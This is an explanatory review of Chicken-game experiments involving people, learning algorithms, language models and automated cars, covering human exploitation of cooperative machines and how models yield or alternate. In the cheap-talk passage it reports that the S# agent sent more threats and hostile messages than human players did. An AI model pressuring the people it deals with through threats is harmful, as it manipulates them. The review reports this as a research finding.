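Replacing one of two people with a machine can change a game of Chicken in two ways. The machine may play differently from a person, and people may treat it differently even if it plays the same. Some experimenters tell people that they face a machine, to isolate their attitudes towards it, while others hide the opponent's identity to see how well the machine plays.

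### When people know the opponent is a machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had 204 people play a single round of Chicken for points worth two cents each. Each player got 70 points if both yielded and nothing if they collided. If only one yielded, that player got 20 and the other got 100. About half of the players knew they faced a person. The rest knew they faced an AI, which the researchers accurately described as built to reason like a person.

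| | Facing a person | Facing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 69% | 56% |
| Expected the other to yield | 67% | 70% |
| Yielded, among those who expected the other to yield | 73% | 57% |
| Yielded, among those who expected the other to stand firm | 62% | 53% |

People expected the AI to yield about as often as a person would, but they yielded to it less. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to exploit an AI's expected cooperation than a person's. Distrust can't explain the difference, because in Chicken a player who expects the opponent not to yield does better by yielding. A wish to beat the machine doesn't seem to explain it either, because people cooperated with the AI almost as often as with each other in Stag Hunt (80% compared with 86%), where a player could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up half of their own payoff. In another game, people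 who had exploited a kind partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

Players who expected a firm opponent had the best reason to yield, yet they yielded less often than players who expected their opponent to yield (last row of the table, calculated from the published counts). Only about 30 people in each condition expected firmness, so this difference may be due to chance, but the players were clearly not all choosing the best reply to their own forecasts.

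Against people who yield 69% of the time, yielding also earns fewer points, averaging about 55 compared with 69 for standing firm. The break-even probability in this game is 3/5, so at the mixed equilibrium players would yield only 40% of the time. The players who stood firm against the AI were therefore closer to this equilibrium. If the AI yielded as often as people did to each other, these players' firmness raised the collision rate from about 9% to 14%.

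The evidence for the gap of 13 percentage points is not very strong. The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test. In follow-up experiments, another 214 people played Chicken against an AI with a different description, and more of them yielded. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people's greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

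The evidence is stronger in their Trust game, in which the second player chose after seeing that the first had cooperated. Of the second players, 75% repaid a person's cooperation, but only 34% repaid an AI's. These players could exploit their partner without risk, whereas in Chicken a player who tries to exploit an opponent may crash. This suggests that people would take more advantage of a machine if they were certain it would yield.

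*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) calls people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". Language-model agents that acted fairly overcame this penalty, but those that acted selfishly or altruistically did not. If the same is true in Chicken, an agent that always gives way will not persuade people to give way in return.

### An opponent that turns firm

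In *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran a much longer game, in which students played 150 rounds against a program. The program mostly tried to take turns for 50 rounds, mostly stood firm for the next 50, and then went back to taking turns. Some students believed they were playing the experimenter in the next room, and others knew they were playing a computer. Each player scored 0 if both yielded and lost 1,000 points if they collided. If only one yielded, that player lost 300 and the other gained 300.

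The researchers counted how often each pattern of play appeared in overlapping windows of three rounds. The turn-taking pattern appeared 4.8 times per 50 rounds among students who thought they faced a person, and 2.4 times among those who knew they faced a computer. But two players choosing at random produced it 7.5 times in the researchers' simulation, so neither group was really taking turns.

The students did badly against the firm program. They lost about 650 points per round in the middle phase, but would have lost at most 300 by always yielding. Losses that high mean that at least about half of the rounds must have ended in a collision. Everyone started with 20,000 points. A student who always yielded would have finished no lower than −25,000, but all 18 students in the analysis finished at −35,000 or below.

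Some of this may come from the experiment's design. A student had to press a key within three seconds to yield but could stand firm by doing nothing, so anyone distracted or too slow crashed. The points may also have had no cash value. Nobody told the students that the program had become firmer, so some may have accepted collisions hoping to bring back the earlier pattern.

Kim and colleagues also report the group sizes inconsistently. They write that they excluded two students from the group that thought they faced a person, but their table of scores lists ten students in that group and eight in the other. The difference in turn-taking is weak evidence because of this inconsistency and the small number of players.

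### A machine that bullies first and compromises later

Crandall, who had designed M-Qubed, later developed a faster learner called S++. It chooses among ready-made strategies, which include bullying, offering a fair compromise and punishing refusals, and learning a best reply. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the highest average payoff that each strategy could bring.
2. Set aside the strategies that can't meet its current aspiration.
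3. Choose one of the others and follow it for several rounds.
4. Move the aspiration towards the average payoff from those rounds.

Suppose two copies of S++ play Chicken, where a player gets 1 for standing firm while the other yields, 0.84 if both yield, 0.33 for yielding alone and 0 if both stand firm. Both copies start with an aspiration of 1, which they can reach only by bullying, so both stand firm and get 0. If each aspiration falls by a tenth after every such attempt, it drops to 0.9 and then to 0.81. Mutual yielding now gives each copy more than its aspiration, so the two can settle on it. Against an opponent that never yields, the aspiration keeps falling until S++ accepts 0.33.

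*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that used these payoffs with 58 people, almost all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four different games of at least 50 rounds, without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a program. Over the four games, S++ scored about as well against people as people did against each other. In Chicken, two copies of S++ sometimes took more than 50 rounds to stop trying to bully each other, which would be too long for two vehicles at a junction.

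*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30% of rounds across the four games. Pairs of people didn't reach it consistently either. The study also compared 25 algorithms across all types of two-player, two-action games. Bully, which is simply firm in Chicken, tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in games of 50,000 rounds, but ranked 20th by its worst result against any opponent.

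### What cheap talk changed

S++ could communicate only through its moves. Crandall and colleagues therefore built S#, which can also exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. S# describes the strategy it is following, and when its partner proposes a plan, it favours strategies that fit that plan.

In their final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game against each other and against S#. The interface hid who the opponent was. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. This result combines the three games, so the effect in Chicken alone could be larger or smaller.

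S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. But players rated S# as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity and useful communication, and many couldn't tell that it was a program. S# also usually carried out the plans it proposed, while a sizable share of the people broke some of their promises.

Many people also stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, and almost always lost by it. The payoffs from the 2014 experiment show why. A player who stands firm against a partner who yields gains 0.16 once, but if the partner responds by standing firm for even one round, the player loses 0.51 by yielding or 0.84 by colliding. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had kept their promises and continued to cooperate, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

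A machine might do worse when people know what it is. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and others, in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing a machine. A company whose agent must identify itself as a machine can't assume that it will get the results S# got when people didn't know what they were playing.

### Asking a language model to predict first

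In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models on ten-round games of many types, then studied two games in depth, neither of which was Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. The other game, Battle of the Sexes, has the same structure as the concert game in the research on fairness. Each player gets 10 points if both choose that player's favourite, 7 if both choose the other player's favourite, and nothing if their choices differ.

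Many pairs of people solve this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated. GPT-4 chose its favourite option in every round and therefore scored nothing in half of them. It could detect the pattern, because when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, its predictions followed the alternation from the fifth round. It also began to alternate from that round when they asked it to predict before choosing its own move.

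Predicting also made GPT-4 give way more often to a firm opponent. Against a program that always insisted on its own favourite, GPT-4 gave way in six rounds out of ten normally, and in nine when it predicted first. This put the predicting version at a disadvantage against the ordinary version, which got its favourite in nearly every round. Q-learners gave in to Bully in much the same way.

Then 195 people played both games against one version or the other, without knowing whether the opponent was human. In Battle of the Sexes, they matched more often and scored more against the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change. People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

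The same prompt may not prevent collisions in Chicken. A model that expects a firm opponent has a reason to yield, but one that expects a cautious opponent has a reason to stand firm. Most of the models in the studies of Chicken were already cautious, so two copies of a model could be more likely to collide if each predicted the other's move. Newer models that reason before answering may also predict the opponent's move without being asked.

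### Language models as stand-ins for people

If language models made the same choices as people, researchers could use them to study collisions that would be too expensive or dangerous to test. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the games that more than 500 visitors had played at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. Each game lasted one round. The payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, but the other two payoffs varied, making 121 games. Twenty of them have Chicken's payoff ordering, which the researchers call snowdrift.

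Across all 121 games, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the human choices. Its cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium. On average, it cooperated 40% of the time, against 48% for people. Qwen2.5 7B was closer to the equilibrium than to people, and Mistral 7B was close to neither.

These figures are weak evidence about behavior in Chicken, because a model can get a high correlation just by cooperating more in games where cooperation is obviously best. In the snowdrift games, the equilibrium rate of yielding changes gradually with the payoffs, but Llama's choices were closer to all-or-nothing. Cera Palatsi and colleagues don't give separate average rates for these games.

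The original study of the festival visitors does allow a rough estimate for people. It sorted them into types:

| Type | Share of people | What the rule implies in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Envious: tries not to fall behind | 30% | Stand firm |
| Pessimist: picks the option with the better worst case | 21% | Yield |
| Optimist: goes for the highest possible payoff | 20% | Stand firm |
| Trustful: always cooperates | 17% | Yield |
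| No clear pattern | 12% | Either |

If people without a clear pattern yield half the time, these shares imply that people yield in 44% of rounds. The rules give the same answer in all 20 snowdrift games, even though the break-even probability ranges from 1/5 to 5/6. Real players probably responded to the payoffs more than this, but the types suggest that many people use a simple rule without estimating what the opponent will do.

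Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers prompted it and filtered its answers. When they asked for a bare answer, its choices looked almost random, so they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to reject illogical answers. They chose the final prompts by how well the models did in games where cooperation is the only sensible choice, which is fairer than tuning them to match the human data. But answers failed the logic check most often when the two varying payoffs were both high, as they are in Chicken, and up to a quarter of the answers to a game were never checked.

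The models had been treating the games as contests, so the prompt also told them that only their own points mattered. This may have removed a motive that people had, since the envious type was the largest group among the people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for 320 more games, which will be a better test once people play them.

### Automated cars that stop for everyone

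If a driverless car brakes for anyone in its way, other drivers can predict that it will yield. Suppose a driver gains 10 points by pushing in front of it and loses 30,000 in a crash. On average, the driver gains by pushing in if the car fails to stop less than about once in 3,000 encounters. Better sensors and brakes therefore make the car easier to exploit. Human drivers are somewhat harder to exploit because they may be distracted or angry, and so are less certain to stop.

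The philosopher Ophelia Deroy warned in *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), LMU's press release about the one-round experiments, that automated cars could cause traffic jams if nobody lets them merge. Her forecast is reasonable, but it extrapolates from games with a top prize of two dollars. A driver who misjudges an automated car risks much more, and one who blocks it may also delay a passenger.

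Shirado and colleagues (2023) studied partly automated vehicles, not self-driving cars, in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They had 150 pairs of people drive robotic vehicles by remote control. Automatic braking made people more likely to give way, and communication helped them make mutual concessions. With automatic steering, people pursued their own interests and did not develop a habit of returning favours. This may be because a driver with automatic braking still decides whether to give way, while automatic steering avoids the collision without either driver making a concession that the other could repay.

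Both drivers in each pair were people, so the experiment shows how assistance changes the way they treat each other, not whether they exploit a car that always stops. Testing that would require comparing how often people cut in front of recognisable driverless cars and ordinary cars at the same junctions. Surveys and simulations would be weaker evidence, because people may not do what they say they would, and simulated pedestrians exploit the car only if their programmed rules or rewards lead them to.

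### People, trained learners and language models compared

Researchers have rarely tested people, trained learners and language models on the same game under the same conditions, so the table gives the closest evidence and marks the gaps. "Trained learners" covers simple adaptive rules and deep reinforcement learners.

| | People | Trained learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often they yield in Chicken** | 59% in Duffy and Feltovich's game (equilibrium 60%); 69% to a person and 56% to an AI in Karpus and colleagues' game (equilibrium 40%) | In a pair of naive learners, one ends up always yielding and the other never; rates for other learners depend heavily on their training partners | Over 91% for 20 of Affonso's 25 models; from 4% to 100% among Mammadli and colleagues' ten |
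| **Response to a credible commitment to stand firm** | **No comparable data.** People often refuse small ultimatum offers, where refusing costs little | Q-learners yield to Bully about 95% of the time, but only after learning from collisions | **No comparable data.** Models often stood firm when told that the other side was bound to yield |
| **Response to an empty threat** | **No comparable data** | **No comparable data.** Most receive no messages | **No comparable data in Chicken.** Some older models gave in to pointless threats |
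| **Taking turns** | 17 of 24 fixed pairs reached lasting cooperation in a route game; Kim and colleagues' students rarely alternated with a program | 10 of 100 pairs of Kimbrough and Lu's Q-learners took strict turns at d = 1 | **No comparable data in Chicken.** GPT-4 alternated in Battle of the Sexes only when it predicted first |

In the first row, language models look more cautious than people, but the payoffs differ. People yielded about as often as the equilibrium predicts in one game and much more often in the other. Affonso's models may have faced a much worse collision than either group of people did, which would justify their caution.

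The Q-learners' entry for commitment doesn't measure how they respond to a visible commitment, because Bully gives no sign before play begins that it will stand firm. In a fair comparison, people, trained learners and language models would all see the same proof that an opponent can't yield, and the measure would be how many give way in the first round. The learners would first need training against opponents that sometimes show such proof, because otherwise they wouldn't have learned what it indicates. Repeating the test with an opponent that only announces it won't yield, without proof, would fill most of the row on empty threats.
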